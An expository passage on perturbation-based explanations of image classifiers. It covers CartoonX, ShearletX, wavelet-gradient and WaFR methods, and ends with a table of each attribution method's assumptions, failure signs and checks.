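A wavelet transform converts a photograph from a grid of pixels into a sum of patterns, each with a position, size and direction. A number called a coefficient sets the strength of each pattern. A few coarse patterns can describe a clear sky, but a sharp edge needs many fine ones.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this in CartoonX. They put the mask on the coefficients, replace the hidden ones with noise, and minimise

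average change in the classifier's output + λ × sum of the mask values

The kept coefficients form a simplified picture. Fine detail adds much more to the sum than large smooth areas do, so it survives only if the classifier's output depends on it. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) describes the pixel version of this search as producing jittery explanations and argues that the smoother pictures are easier to interpret.

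The output is a picture rather than a heatmap, and a grey area in it may mean only that a few coarse coefficients were easy to keep. In one example, MobileNetV3 gave the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog, and the simplified picture looked like a man holding a baby. The model may have mistaken the dog for a baby, but this explanation depends on a person recognising a baby in a blurred image. Kolek and colleagues also show failures in which they could not interpret the picture.

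On 100 ImageNet photographs, CartoonX changed the classifier's output less than the other methods did when each kept the same share of its components. The comparison is somewhat uneven because one coarse wavelet can describe a much larger part of an image than one pixel can. Kolek and colleagues found that random wavelet coefficients did no better than random pixels, which partly answers this objection. A stricter control would keep the largest coefficients without using the classifier to choose them, as image compression does.

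### ShearletX and the problem of edges

ShearletX, the later method of Kolek and colleagues, replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are much better suited to evidence like the circular outline because they are longer and can point in many directions. In an image 256 pixels wide, a shearlet 4 pixels wide is about 32 pixels long, so about 11 could cover the outline, compared with about 88 wavelets of the same width.

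The method maximises

average class probability − λ₁ × sum of the mask values − λ₂ × sum of the absolute pixel values in the kept picture

The last term removes the blurry areas that CartoonX tends to leave. Neither penalty depends on how far apart the kept parts are, so scattered marks are no harder to keep than clustered ones. The marks are harder to separate from a busy background if both contribute to the same coefficients.

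A theorem partly protects ShearletX against artefacts. As the patterns get finer, their coefficients shrink more slowly at an edge than in a smooth area. Multiplying the coefficients by mask values between 0 and 1 cannot slow the shrinking, so the mask cannot create an edge where the image had none. The proof applies only to images of unlimited resolution. In digital photographs, Kolek and colleagues found that ShearletX created a few new edges, more than smooth masks but fewer than unrestricted ones.

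The guarantee covers the picture that the user sees, which contains only the kept coefficients. During the search, the classifier receives those coefficients plus noise, which can create edges. The theorem also doesn't prevent a mask from selecting real edges that together form a new shape. In a photograph of hangers that MobileNetV3 had misclassified, ShearletX showed a crab. The network may have responded to that crab, or the search may have assembled it.

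Kolek and colleagues also scored each explanation by dividing the class probability it retained by the amount of image information it kept. ShearletX beat the smooth masks on all three versions of this score. One version measures information by the sum of absolute pixel values, which ShearletX's search already minimises, so ShearletX has an advantage there. Running ShearletX takes about five times as long as finding a smooth mask.

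These masks take far more information to describe than RISE's. Choosing which 2% of 65,536 wavelet coefficients to keep takes about 9,300 bits, compared with about 59 for a RISE mask. Their simplicity, and the protection it gives, comes from the kind of parts they are built from. Both methods are also preservation games, so under the either rule they can keep one dog and remove the other.

### Later work with wavelets

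*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) takes gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients instead of searching for a mask. Adding up the results at each scale shows whether the network relies more on fine or coarse detail. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine detail than networks trained to resist adversarial noise did, a difference that a normal heatmap could not show. The method would also help with the outline, where a smooth mask marks the right area but not which detail inside it matters.

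Danese and colleagues tested scattered evidence directly with WaFR, their November 2026 method. WaFR divides a large image into 16 squares, hides each in turn, and subdivides those whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect. It then ranks the remaining areas using random masks like RISE's and a simple model built partly from wavelets. When a classifier added up evidence from separate targets, WaFR found at least 95% of the targets. On 1,024-pixel images, it needed 178 classifier runs for one target and 585 for 16.

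A search can therefore find scattered evidence if hiding each piece lowers the score and there are enough runs to follow every piece. Danese and colleagues accept that this search can miss redundant evidence, because hiding one piece then leaves the score unchanged. The random masks may still detect it, but only at the resolution of a 16×16 grid.

The wavelets contributed little to this success. On the synthetic images, removing them from the model did not change the accuracy of the highest-ranked pixel, while removing the step-by-step division lowered it from 0.997 to 0.665.

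### Assumptions and checks

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report them alongside the heatmap. They cite a study of six methods in which the median correlation between two rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. The four-cell results show how this disagreement can arise even when every method works correctly. The table lists the main assumption behind each restriction, a sign that the assumption has failed, and a check users can run.

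| Method | Restriction | Main assumption | Sign of failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | Penalties on size and roughness; coarse grid | The evidence forms a few compact regions | A broad, even mask, or a different mask from a new start | Blur the marked area with a plain box |
| Extremal Perturbations | Fixed area; soft discs | One region of the chosen size holds the evidence | The score keeps rising as the area grows | Hide the kept region and see whether the label survives |
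| RISE | Random masks from a coarse grid | The evidence is visible at the scale of a cell, and averages describe it well | Nearly flat raw values, or patches that move between runs | Repeat with new masks; hide bright regions separately and together |
| Ablation Paths | Nested masks; Gaussian filter | One order of importance suits every mask size | A straight-line fall in the score, or a highlighted corner | Change the filter width and plot the score along the path |
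| Occlusion Explanation | Rectangles, divided only where the label depends on them | Important pixels lie in important rectangles | Four equal rectangles at the first division, or a very large final set | Use new cuts; test the discarded rectangles together |
| Information bottleneck | A limit on the signal let through; smoothing | One layer shows the evidence, and the cheapest sufficient signal represents it | The map changes greatly with the layer or β | Try another layer; hide the top region and look for a substitute |
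| CartoonX and ShearletX | Few wavelet or shearlet coefficients | The simplified picture reflects how the network uses the full photograph | The picture shows an object that the photograph does not contain | Run the classifier on the displayed picture without noise |
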